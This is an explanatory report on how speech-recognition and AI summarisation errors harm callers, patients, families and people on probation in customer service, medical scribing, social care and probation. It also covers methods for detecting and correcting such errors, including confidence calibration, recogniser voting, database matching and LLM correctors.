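The simplest harm is delay. In Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence*, a man called Pete describes giving his debit card details to a fake Boots promotion and then trying to stop the thieves from using them. It took him 25 minutes to reach a person at Boots and about 45 minutes to reach one at Action Fraud, the British fraud-reporting service, where automated systems passed him around twice. The thieves had his card details during those 70 or so minutes. Pete blames "AI bots", though some of them may have been ordinary phone menus. A voice agent that keeps mistranscribing a caller's account number causes a similar delay,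 because she can't report a stolen card until she has passed the identity check.

In *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, Corbeels (2026) uses a stroke patient's failed calls to argue that a business needs to give callers a way to reach a human before it installs an AI receptionist. A stroke can slur a person's speech, and every commercial recogniser failed on severely slurred speech in the tests of dysarthric speech described earlier. The callers these systems are most likely to misunderstand may therefore include some with the most urgent reasons to call.

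A wrong figure can also seem more credible when an agent repeats it. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer a new subscription price of $69.50 for 24 rolls. The customer had been paying $66 for 48, so the price per roll would have more than doubled. The "24" was a typo for 48, and the real increase was about 5%. When the customer questioned the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price, and the company then suspended the agent. This was not a transcription error, but a voice agent that relies on a wrong database field could make the same mistake.

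Automatic processes can make a wrong entry hard to reverse. In The European's *When AI customer service fails, don't blame technology*, a contributor describes waiting at home for a parcel while the driver recorded that nobody was in. The delivery company's system turned this single entry into "multiple failed attempts" and sent the parcel back without giving anyone a chance to step in. This is one customer's account, and the driver made the first error, but a misheard address or date entered in the same field could set off the same process.

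A company's records can also contain promises that customers never made. At the Chinese lender described earlier, customers had never made about one in six of the promises that automated callers recorded. The research assistant who checked these records worked from transcripts, not audio. If the recogniser had turned "I can't pay on Friday" into "I can pay on Friday", the assistant would have counted it as a genuine promise. If a borrower with a false promise on file then doesn't pay, it will look to the next person who opens the account as if she broke her word.

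An agent can also make the opposite mistake and confirm a change without making it, as happened in the simulated calls described earlier. The customer may find out only when she is charged a late-payment fee. If the transcript contains the agent's assurance, it at least supports her complaint.

Transcription errors can also affect how people judge a speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans one-minute clips of talks. Some clips had accurate subtitles, and others had Google Meet subtitles with about 31% of the words wrong. Viewers rated each speaker's clarity and apparent knowledge on a five-point scale. With the inaccurate subtitles, the average rating fell from 3.98 to 3.48 for speakers with an Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 for speakers with an American accent.

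The viewers could hear the speaker clearly but still marked him down for the software's mistakes. Someone judging a complaint from a transcript alone is even less able to separate what the speaker said from the software's errors. Current recognisers rarely have error rates as high as 31% on clear speech, so the effect in an ordinary call file is probably smaller. The speaker's accent made no measurable difference when the subtitles were equally bad, but in practice software transcribes some accents less accurately, so people with those accents would be marked down more.

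### When a language model absorbs an error and when it hides one

A language model that summarises a call can correct some of the transcript's mistakes, because people repeat themselves. If the customer in the first example later says "so when will it arrive?", her question is good evidence that she didn't want to cancel. The model can also ignore a missing "the" and infer from the rest of a conversation that "sport" should be "support".

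Repetition helps with figures too. Suppose that a recogniser gets an amount wrong 5% of the time, that the caller mentions it three times, and that the summary uses whichever version appears most often. With independent errors, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The risk stays at 5% for a detail the caller mentions only once, and for one the recogniser gets wrong the same way every time, such as an unusual surname.

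Summaries hide errors when the wrong version makes sense and nothing else in the conversation contradicts it. They can also hide errors that a reader of the transcript would have noticed, such as the nonsensical passages Harrington and colleagues found in their transcripts. A language model may leave such a passage out of the summary or replace it with something that makes sense, and either way the reader sees no sign that anything went wrong.

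Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, measured how many transcription errors language models can tolerate. They had a synthetic voice read transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases, added echo and increasing amounts of office noise, and transcribed the audio with a small version of Whisper. Four language models then summarised the meetings, answered questions about the interviews and court cases, and sorted utterances from other meetings into types such as statements and questions.

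The quality of transcript summaries fell by a statistically significant amount once the word error rate reached about 20%, though this threshold ranged from 7% to 30% depending on the model writing the summary. GPT-4o-mini wrote the best summaries from fairly clean transcripts, but the other models overtook it as errors increased. A buyer who tests summaries only on clear recordings could therefore pick the wrong model for noisy ones.

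Summary quality depended on the kind of errors as well as their number. Shapira and colleagues corrected one type of word at a time and compared the gain in quality with the amount of correction it took. Relative to the amount of correction, fixing names improved GPT-4o-mini's summaries the most, and fixing verbs barely improved them. In the worst transcripts, correcting all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs lowered the WER from about 90% to about 40%. The resulting summaries were much better than those from other transcripts with a WER of 40%.

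The best recognisers do far better than the 20% limit on most speech, and Shapira and colleagues' result shows that the gist usually survives within that limit. It doesn't show that a particular dose or date survives, because they had a language model judge which of two summaries was better overall, and a summary with one wrong amount can easily win that comparison. The language models were also small or cheap ones from 2024, and current models may repair more errors.

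*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* shows the effect on an individual more clearly. It used recordings of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about life in lockdown. Each had filled in a standard questionnaire that scores anxiety and depression from 0 to 21. Three language models estimated these scores from human transcripts and from transcripts by three sizes of Whisper, which had word error rates of 8.6% to 10.1%. Even the most accurate Whisper model made about 13 errors in an average recording of 152 words.

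The table gives the correlation between the models' estimates and people's own answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank everyone in the same order.

| Model and scale | Human transcript | 8.6% WER | 10.1% WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, anxiety | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, anxiety | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anxiety | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4, depression | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
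| Gemma-2-9B, depression | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, depression | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Transcription errors usually lowered the correlation a little. The estimates weren't very good even without these errors, so the language model was a bigger problem than the recogniser. Phi-4's anxiety estimates improved with the worst transcripts. The model had been treating "erm" as a sign of anxiety, and Whisper tends to leave hesitations out.

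Averages over 111 people show little about how any one person is affected. When a machine transcript replaced the human one, between a fifth and a quarter of the estimates changed by more than one point with Phi-4 and Gemma, and more than half did with Llama. A score of 7 counts as normal, 8 as borderline and 11 as clinical, so a small change can put someone in a different category. Some of these changes are random, because the models don't give the same answer every time.

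Llama became much less consistent when the transcripts had errors. The researchers ran each model three times on every transcript and measured how well the runs agreed, with 1 as full agreement. Llama's score fell from 0.75 on human transcripts to 0.36 on transcripts with a word error rate of 10.1% for anxiety, and from 0.82 to 0.38 for depression. Phi-4 and Gemma stayed at about 0.9 or above throughout, so a clinic would have to test its own model to know whether transcription errors make it less consistent.

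The researchers also asked each model which words in the transcript had influenced its score. About a fifth of the words and phrases Llama gave weren't in the transcript, while more than 93% of those from Phi-4 and Gemma were. Models often gave similar scores but cited quite different words. Supporting quotations can therefore make a score look better founded than it is.

### Notes of medical consultations

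An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the medical note. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, tested these products before approving 20 of them for doctors to buy. Every vendor received the same two recordings of simulated visits and returned the notes its system wrote. Medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings.

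All 20 approved systems made mistakes. The auditor counted systems rather than notes, but each system wrote up two visits, so the counts give a minimum and maximum for how many of the 40 notes were affected.

| Mistake | Systems, out of 20 | Notes, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 | 9 to 18 |
| Wrong drug | 12 | 12 to 24 |
| Missing details about mental health | 17 | About 23 |

The last figure is more exact because the auditor reports that six of the 17 systems left out such details in both tests.

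Some of these mistakes would be easier for a later reader to catch than others. Some systems invented the finding "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A doctor who reads that a year later could assume that a colleague had examined the patient and skip the examination. Other systems added referrals or blood tests that the doctor hadn't mentioned. Staff might question those when they came to book them, but an omission would give the next doctor nothing to question.

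A wrong drug in the note is the most alarming of the three errors, but the doctor usually issues the prescription separately, so the patient may still get the right medicine. The harm would come later, if another doctor relied on the note to check for interactions or renew the treatment.

The vendors produced the notes on their own premises, with no live demonstration. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. The notes still contained mistakes. But the test covered only two simulated visits. The list of approved systems also dates from April 2025, so current versions may do better.

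Supply Ontario gave accuracy little weight when it scored vendors. Accurate notes could earn a vendor 20 of the 530 available points, while a presence in Ontario could earn 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still have earned 510 points, above the pass mark of 371. The agency has since agreed to set minimum scores for future purchases but rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy more weight.

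The test didn't include notes written by doctors. A doctor who writes up a visit from memory at the end of the day also forgets things, and may forget more than the software leaves out. A fair comparison would have needed doctors to write up the same two visits, and evaluators to mark all the notes without knowing who or what had written each one. The audit shows that the software's drafts weren't safe to file unread, but it doesn't show that patients were better off before doctors used the software.

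Even an accurate transcript can do harm if it goes to the wrong people. The auditor describes a breach at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, when a former staff member's unapproved transcription tool recorded patients' details at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Automatic distribution also makes errors harder to correct, because correcting the patient's file doesn't change the copies in people's inboxes.

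### Social-care files

British social workers took up AI transcription early, partly because paperwork leaves them only about a fifth of the working week for seeing people. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) describes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body where she is an associate director. The institute interviewed social workers and people who buy and evaluate the tools in 17 local authorities. In 2025, 85 authorities used one such tool. Family doctors have access to similar software. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, says 98% of GPs can use it through a single platform, but this figure doesn't show how many do.

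Most of the social workers liked the tools, but they also described serious mistakes, from "gibberish" in place of names to a false report of suicidal thoughts. According to Parker, social workers had caught these mistakes. The study shows that such errors occur, but not how many got into files unnoticed, and it included too few interviews to estimate an error rate.

A false report of suicidal thoughts could change how a council treats a family. If a parent says "I'd never hurt myself" and the summary records thoughts of self-harm, the next social worker may treat the parent as a danger to the child. Leaving out a real warning could be worse, because someone reading the file wouldn't know that help was needed. In Ontario's test of medical scribes, missing mental-health details were the most common mistake, which suggests that councils should check for omissions at least as carefully as for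 made-up details.

Summaries can also mislead without containing a false statement. Parker warns of slight but persistent gender bias in how models summarise cases. Suppose a model tends to write that a man "is unable to wash without help" and that a woman "needs some support with washing". Each sentence could pass a check against the recording. The difference appears only when someone compares many summaries, so a social worker reading one file would miss it. If a manager then used these summaries to allocate hours of care, women would get fewer hours.

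Parker accepts that, even with their errors, the tools may produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes. That's quite possible, since notes written from memory have gaps too. But she also reports that councils choosing between tools have no detailed information on how they compare for accuracy or bias.

These records also reach the courts. In a lecture on family justice published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), the speaker said that court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use transcription tools. A judge deciding where a child should live may therefore be reading an AI summary of a conversation, several steps removed from what the parent said.

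### Probation and the courts

Justice Transcribe, which transcribes and summarises probation officers' meetings with the people they supervise, is the largest British programme for which the government publishes figures. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that the tool summarised more than 1.2 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 29 July 2026 and may have saved about 200,000 hours. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports that by 14 September the tool had summarised more than 1.5 million meetings and over 12,000 officers had access to it.

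The ministry didn't measure the hours saved. It assumed a saving of ten minutes per meeting and multiplied:

1,200,000 × 10 minutes = 200,000 hours

An earlier release gave 25,000 hours on the same assumption. The figure grows with every meeting, and the ministry calls it illustrative and notes that it doesn't account for the quality of the summaries. It also doesn't allow for differences in how long officers spend correcting drafts, and those corrections could use up the ten minutes. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews, some social workers spent a few minutes checking a transcript and others spent hours.

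Harrington and colleagues point out that the published data include no measure of accuracy. The explorer nevertheless states that the tool has improved the quality and consistency of case records. That may be true, but a count of meetings isn't evidence for it. Even if only one summary in a thousand contained a serious mistake, 1.5 million meetings would have produced 1,500 such summaries.

A probation record can affect someone's liberty. If a man on probation says "I haven't been drinking" and the summary records that he has, his officer may assess him as a higher risk, and a colleague who takes over the case will start from that assessment. Harrington and colleagues also note that with Justice Transcribe, the officer may check only the summary. An officer who remembers the meeting well could still catch the mistake, but might miss it when checking the draft after five more meetings.

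The ministry is now extending the technology to material that judges use directly. The explorer describes a pilot in which the software drafts notes of interviews for pre-sentence reports, which help a court decide a sentence. The practitioner reviews the notes, which are only one of several sources for the report. A related tool, Judicial Transcribe, turns evidence and oral decisions into case notes and hearing records throughout the Immigration and Asylum Chamber. In September the official transparency records for all three uses were still being prepared.

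The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* describes a study of whether Justice Transcribe can meet the accuracy standard that contractors must meet for Crown Court proceedings. The aim is worthwhile, since victims have had to pay hundreds or even thousands of pounds to find out exactly what was said in court. The same test would be useful for probation meetings, where the tool is already used and the speech is less formal and probably harder to transcribe.

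### When nobody keeps the audio

A recording can settle a disagreement about a transcript, but many organisations don't keep recordings for long. A leaflet for people whose social workers use Beam Notes says the material normally stays available for 30 to 60 days, sometimes longer, before the company permanently deletes it. The leaflet presents this as protection for the person recorded, and it is, since few people would want a council to store recordings of their worst moments indefinitely.

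Disputes often start after the audio has been deleted. Suppose a social worker visits a mother on 1 March and the system deletes the audio on 31 March. In June the mother's lawyer shows her a statement in the record of the visit that she talked about suicide. She denies it, and without the audio nobody can find out whether she did.

In Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE calls this potentially a "fatal flaw". A family court can't take a child into care until it finds that the case meets a legal threshold of harm, and a report of suicidal thoughts may be part of the evidence. Without audio, the court can't tell a hallucination from an accurate record. Lefley also warns that a parent who did report suicidal thoughts can blame the software, knowing that no recording exists to prove otherwise.

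Social workers relied on handwritten notes for decades, and courts managed without audio, but a social worker who wrote her own note could at least be questioned about what she had heard and why she had chosen those words. If software wrote the sentence and she approved it along with forty others, she may not remember that part of the conversation, and the draft may have shaped what she does remember.

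Lefley notes that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress that it is important to keep the original audio when AI transcribes material for criminal cases. Family courts also make life-changing decisions, so it's hard to see why their evidence should get less protection. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and families to agree on a standard that accounts for privacy and storage.

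Storage is the weaker of those two concerns. Speech compressed to 24 kilobits a second takes about 11 megabytes an hour, so 1.5 million hour-long meetings would need around 16 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Keeping the recordings secure costs more than the drives, and a leak would be disastrous. One compromise would be to keep the audio until the person has seen the written record and had a fair chance to dispute it, and to keep it longer if the case goes to court.

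### Who answers for a wrong record

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements to customers went against the company, Air Canada. Kiplinger's *Yes, Air Canada Must Pay A Partial Refund For Its Chatbot Error* describes how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. According to Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*, a Canadian tribunal awarded him C$650.88 plus interest and fees. It found that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check what its chatbot told them.

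PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers. The same reasoning should apply to voice agents, since a customer has no more reason to doubt a company's phone line than its website. But a caller will find it harder to prove what she was told. Moffatt's exchange was in writing, while a caller usually has only her memory and the company has the transcript. If the agent promised a refund but the transcript says "we can't refund that", the company may honestly believe that it owes her nothing.

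In social care, the person who signs the record is responsible for errors in it. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers carry this responsibility despite a lack of training and guidance. Parker adds that professionals may be taking on risks they can't assess, because Britain doesn't regulate the underlying models. These findings describe how workplaces divide responsibility, but they don't establish whether a court would hold the social worker, the council or the vendor liable for harm from a false entry.

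Regulators can give vendors some of the responsibility for preventing errors before a tool goes into use. The Ontario auditor points to NHS England's April 2025 guidance, which tells hospitals and doctors to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices and requires vendors to meet clinical standards. Ontario left the final check to doctors, but its approved systems didn't require them to confirm that they had read the note.

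Under the UK GDPR, an organisation must take reasonable steps to keep the personal data it holds accurate, and people can ask it to correct mistakes. But they first have to find out what the record contains. If a parent gets her file from the council and finds a sentence she never said, she has to persuade the council that its record is wrong, and she has little evidence once the audio is gone.

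## Finding and correcting transcript errors with software

Software can catch some transcript errors before anyone acts on them. It can look for signs of errors in the recogniser's own probabilities, other recognisers' transcripts, the audio and a company's records. A language model can also rewrite the text, though it sometimes replaces correct words with wrong ones.

### Word confidence scores

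A speech recogniser's decoder computes a probability for every token it writes, so producing a confidence score for each word takes almost no extra computation. The software averages the probabilities of the word's tokens to get a score between 0 and 1. A company chooses a threshold, and the system highlights any word that scores below it or asks the caller to repeat the word.

The threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the words with a score of 0.8 are right. To check this, researchers sort words into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct words. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of words in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the gap in the worst bin. Suppose that 900 words have an average score of 0.98 and 97% of them are right, while another 100 have an average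 score of 0.70 and only half are right. The expected error is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percentage points

but the maximum error is 20 points, and it falls on the doubtful words that the threshold is supposed to catch.

Jia and Van hamme (2026) found this pattern in a recogniser's raw scores in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*. On audiobooks, the scores had an expected error of 1.7 points but a maximum error of 17.9. The researchers then trained a tiny network to predict whether each word was right, using its score, its rank among the alternatives and the scores of the rest of the sentence. This cut the maximum error to 8.2 points. On volunteers' recordings unlike the training data, the recogniser got nearly half the words wrong, and the maximum error was 47 points with raw scores and 33 with the network. Training the network on similar recordings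 reduced it to 12, so a company would probably need checked transcripts of its own calls to get scores it can trust.

Loud noise can make a speech recogniser give high confidence scores to words it gets wrong. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a medium-sized Whisper model on recordings in which the noise was louder than the speech. About 11% of its tokens were wrong but had confidence scores above 0.7. A second model, which detected overconfident tokens and lowered their scores, reduced that share to 6.6%.

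Even in mild noise, the raw scores were poor at separating correct tokens from wrong ones. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, about a quarter of the wrong tokens passed and about a quarter of the correct ones were flagged. If words behave the same way, a 1,000-word transcript with 50 errors would have about 275 flagged words, of which only about 38 would be errors.

Words that the decoder leaves out of the transcript have no score, so a score threshold cannot find them. These omissions made up 37% of the errors in the recordings from Bradford and Leicester.

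### Voting among recognisers

A company can also run several recognisers on the same audio and merge their transcripts. The standard method, ROVER, dates from 1997. According to *MOVER* (2025), ROVER aligns the transcripts word by word, leaving a blank where a recogniser wrote nothing, and then picks the most common entry at each position.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
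| Recogniser A | please | do | now | cancel | my | order |
| Recogniser B | please | do | not | cancel | – | order |
| Recogniser C | please | do | not | cancel | my | older |
| Merged | please | do | not | cancel | my | order |

Each recogniser makes one mistake here, but in a different place, so the merged transcript is correct.

The system in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) breaks tied votes by average confidence. The one in *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) weights every vote by confidence, which it calculates as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A word made of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, therefore scores 0.9, whereas multiplying the probabilities would give 0.73 and penalise long words.

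Voting among several recognisers may improve accuracy only slightly for the computing it takes. López and Luque (2026), in *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026*, combined seven recognisers to transcribe interviews with elderly people in rural Spain. The word error rate fell from 24.1% for the best single system to 22.2% for all seven, not counting errors in capitals and punctuation. They found that variety among the recognisers mattered more than how accurate each was, and some that improved the result were up to 10 points less accurate than the best one.

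Merging can also add errors. In the Greek-English system, the second recogniser sometimes produced words where the first had correctly produced none, and the merged transcript kept them. The developers solved this by discarding all output whenever the strongest recogniser detected silence.

### Why recognisers agree on the same wrong word

Voting works well only if the recognisers make mistakes on different words, and often they don't. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran three recognisers of different designs on audiobook recordings. Each recogniser missed 30% to 33% of very rare words, which occur less than about once in three million words. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same word about 3% of the time (0.318 × 0.303 × 0.329), but they did so 21.6% of the time.

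Some of those words were probably unclear in the recording, and others were dialect forms such as "hisself" that all three recognisers standardised. Still, voting can't recover a word that none of the recognisers produced.

Similar training data can also lead recognisers to write the same wrong word. If the audio fits both "Smith" and "Smyth", a recogniser trained on far more examples of "Smith" will tend to write "Smith". Any other recogniser trained on similar web captions and text will tend to do the same, so its vote adds almost no evidence. Recognisers can learn the same errors from faulty transcripts too. Lebryk and colleagues found that the highest-scoring open models were prone to repeating mistakes in a test's reference transcripts, and a vote would confirm any mistake that most of the recognisers repeated.

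Two recognisers may contain the same LLM. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested a speech model and a cascade, both built on Llama 3.1, on sorting news stories into four topics. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. In 81% of those cases the transcription was correct, so the shared errors came mostly from the language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text models from the same company, or with the same architecture, were more likely to give the same wrong answer. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Neither study compared transcripts word by word, but a second recogniser with a different kind of decoder is probably a better check than another product built on the same LLM.

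### Warning signs in the audio

Software can check the quality of a recording before anyone transcribes it. In the religious radio study, Bestvater and colleagues used a yes-or-no check of the sound wave. It flags a clip for any one of five problems: little detected speech, quiet speech, speech barely louder than the background, many samples cut off at maximum volume, or long silences.

The error rates given earlier, 7.30% for flagged clips and 4.65% for the rest, make the check look useful, but it flagged only 113 of the 599 clips. Using hours of audio as a stand-in for the number of words, the share of all errors that fell in flagged clips was

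(1.73 × 7.30) / (1.73 × 7.30 + 7.53 × 4.65) ≈ 27%

Nearly three quarters of the errors were therefore in clips that passed the check. A clear recording of an unusual surname, for example, breaks none of the rules. The check may be more useful during a call, when a voice agent can ask the customer to move somewhere quieter.

Overlapping speech is another sign that a software transcript may be wrong. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) examined cases where software assigned high confidence to a transcript that differed from a person's. When voices overlapped, the person's transcript was usually more reliable.

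Some signs of transcription errors appear in the text itself. López and Luque's software reduces three or more identical words in a row to one, which removes the repetition loops that decoders sometimes produce. But on a customer line, the same rule could shorten "seven seven seven" in an account number to "seven".

### Matching names and numbers against a customer database

A company that knows its customers' names can compare them with the transcript. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) sets out one procedure, which takes a transcript and a list of known names and returns a corrected transcript:

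1. Convert the transcribed name and every name on the list into codes for how they sound.
2. Keep up to 50 listed names for which the shared codes make up more than 0.4 of all the codes in the pair.
3. Rank those names by how closely their spelling matches the transcript.
4. Replace the transcribed name with the best acceptable match.

"Smith" and "Smyth" have the same sound codes, and their spellings score 80 out of 100 for similarity. If "Smyth" is transcribed as "Smith" and only Smyth is on the customer list, the software corrects the name. If both names are on the list, it keeps the error, because "Smith" is an exact match and scores 100. If a new customer called Smyth rings and only Smith is on the list, the software may change a correct transcript to a wrong one. Limiting the list to customers with the caller's phone number or postal code would reduce both problems.

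*RECOVER* (2026) uses an LLM to make the final choice, but the LLM can insert only an exact entry from the list, as when it changes "citeva" to "cytiva". This prevents it from inserting an invented name, but it can still choose the wrong entry.

Close matches are riskier with numbers, because account numbers that differ by one digit can belong to different customers. Requiring an exact match is safer if few of the possible numbers are in use. With a million customers and randomly assigned nine-digit numbers, one in a thousand possible numbers is in use, so a misheard number will almost always fail to match. With seven-digit numbers, one in ten is in use, and the agent needs a second detail to be sure it has the right account.

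### When correction by a language model helps

Older correction software used word lists and statistics. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes an early system that looked for errors only among words missing from its vocabulary, so it would have missed the error in "please do now cancel my order", where "now" should be "not". An LLM can consider the whole conversation, but it can also change any word in it, including correct ones.

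Let e be the share of words that are wrong before correction, d the share of those errors that the corrector repairs, and c the share of correct words that it damages. The share of words still wrong afterwards is

r = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)c

With e = 5%, d = 60% and c = 1%,

r = 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%

so correction removes about two fifths of the errors. It stops helping when the damage equals the repairs, which happens at

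c = ed / (1 − e) = 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.95 ≈ 3.2%

For a recogniser that gets only 2% of words wrong, the limit is 1.2%. A corrector that improves a poor transcript can therefore make a good one worse. The formula also leaves out extra words that the corrector adds or removes, which have to be counted separately.

Correction software can introduce errors into many transcripts even if it rarely changes a correct word. If it has a 1% chance of making each correct word wrong, independently of the others, it will introduce at least one error into about 18% of perfect 20-word transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁰).

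### Correctors with and without the audio

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured the errors that correction fixed separately from those it introduced. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own first-draft transcripts and those of another recogniser, each once from the text alone and once with the audio as well. They used 2,260 recordings of synthetic Russian speech, 270 from Russian audiobooks and 284 of English medical dictation. The table gives the share of error-free transcripts in which Gemini introduced at least one error.

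| Transcript | Recordings | Text only | With audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's own draft | Synthetic Russian | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini's own draft | Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini's own draft | Medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Another recogniser's | Synthetic Russian | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Another recogniser's | Russian audiobooks | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Another recogniser's | Medical dictation | 13.8% | 6.9% |

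With the text alone, Gemini reduced the number of errors in 24% to 28% of its own faulty drafts. With the audio as well, it repaired slightly fewer words in those drafts, perhaps because it had already used the same recording to write them. It repaired more words in the other recogniser's transcripts, for which the audio was new evidence. In medical dictation transcribed by Whisper, adding the audio raised the share of all words repaired from 2.1% to 3.3%. The word error rate fell from 16.1% to 14.5% with the audio but didn't improve without it.

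Some of the changes Gemini made from the text alone were alarming. It turned a correct "loss of hair" into "loss of hearing". Whisper had transcribed oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol", and Gemini changed that to OxyContin, an opioid. This change doesn't affect the WER, since it replaced one wrong word with another, but a pharmacist would question "oxyconosol" and might not question OxyContin. Gemini got both passages right when it also had the audio. In another draft, though, it restored the drug name Forxiga from "forxa" using the text alone, but left "forxa" unchanged when it also had the recording.

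The instructions differed between the versions with and without audio, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the audio. The text-only instructions were stricter about leaving doubtful words alone, so they probably don't explain the extra damage. They also ruled out some repairs. The shares for audiobooks and dictation are based on few error-free transcripts, and spelling changes alone counted as errors.

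Other models behaved differently. Voxtral, an open model, edited so rarely that giving it the audio made no consistent difference to how much it damaged the transcripts. Even with the recordings, GPT Audio made the other recogniser's transcripts worse on two of the three sets, raising the error rate by more than eight percentage points on each. A company therefore has to test the model it plans to use, even if that model can process audio.

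### West Frisian and the problem of remembered text

Correction from text alone can work well when the recogniser is weak. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) studied West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. The recogniser supplied its five most likely transcripts of each sentence, and GPT-5.1 wrote a corrected version. On public recordings, this lowered the WER from 13.5% to 8.9%. Always choosing the best of the five transcripts would have given 9.6%, so GPT-5.1 must have supplied correct words that were in none of them.

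This result could come from memorization, because most of the public sentences came from sources such as Wikipedia and may have been in GPT-5.1's training data. Hao and colleagues therefore recorded four people reading 203 sentences that weren't online, 103 from a storybook and 100 that a native speaker wrote for the study.

| | Public sentences | Unpublished sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WER before correction | 13.5% | 21.1% |
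| WER after correction | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Errors repaired (d) | 45.3% | 43.0% |
| Correct words damaged (c), estimated | 1.7% | 2.3% |

GPT-5.1 repaired almost the same share of errors in both sets, which is good evidence that it wasn't mainly reproducing memorized text. The last row is an estimate based on the number of new errors and the number of correct words implied by the WER. With these values, the formula gives the published post-correction error rates.

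The formula also suggests where this corrector would stop being useful. With d at 45.3% and c at 1.7%, it breaks even when

e = c / (c + d) = 1.7 / 47.0 ≈ 3.6%

The best English recognisers already make fewer errors than that on read and prepared speech, so a corrector with these rates would make their transcripts worse. GPT-5.1 would probably damage fewer words in English, which it handles much better, but it might also repair fewer, because the errors a good recogniser leaves are often plausible.

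The choice of LLM also mattered. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, slightly raised the WER on the public sentences when it had not been trained for the task. After the researchers trained it, it lowered the WER by only 0.1 points.

### Accepting transcripts unseen

Software can also select transcripts that are safe to use without a check, leaving their text unchanged. A stricter selection rule accepts fewer transcripts, but fewer of those it accepts are wrong. The rule's precision is the share of accepted transcripts that are correct.

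*Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule on Dutch children reading words and sentences aloud. The software accepted a transcript only if it matched the text the child was supposed to read. Of 1,550 quiet recordings, the best recogniser's transcripts passed for 651 (42.0%), and 640 of those were right, a precision of 98.3%. The researchers also tested rules that combined three recognisers. The shares accepted under those rules, given below, are calculated from their published results.

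| Transcript accepted if | Quiet: accepted | Quiet: precision | Noisy: accepted | Noisy: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three recognisers matches the text | 46% | 96.2% | 25% | 97.9% |
| The best recogniser matches it | 42% | 98.3% | 18% | 99.3% |
| All three match it | 28% | 99.3% | 3% | 100% |

A school that tolerates two mistakes per hundred accepted transcripts could use the middle rule and skip the check on 42% of quiet recordings. If it tolerates only one, it would have to use the strictest rule and could skip the check on 28%. The perfect score on noisy recordings comes from only about 67 transcripts, so the true error rate could be as high as about 4%.

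The best recogniser's WER on a cleaned-up part of the noisy set was 70%, but the transcripts the rule accepted were nearly always right, because wrong transcripts rarely match the expected text by accident. The main danger is that a recogniser will correct the reader's mistakes, which are what a teacher is looking for in a reading test. For example, one child read "schrappen" where the text had "schrapen", but the recogniser wrote "schrapen" and the rule accepted it.

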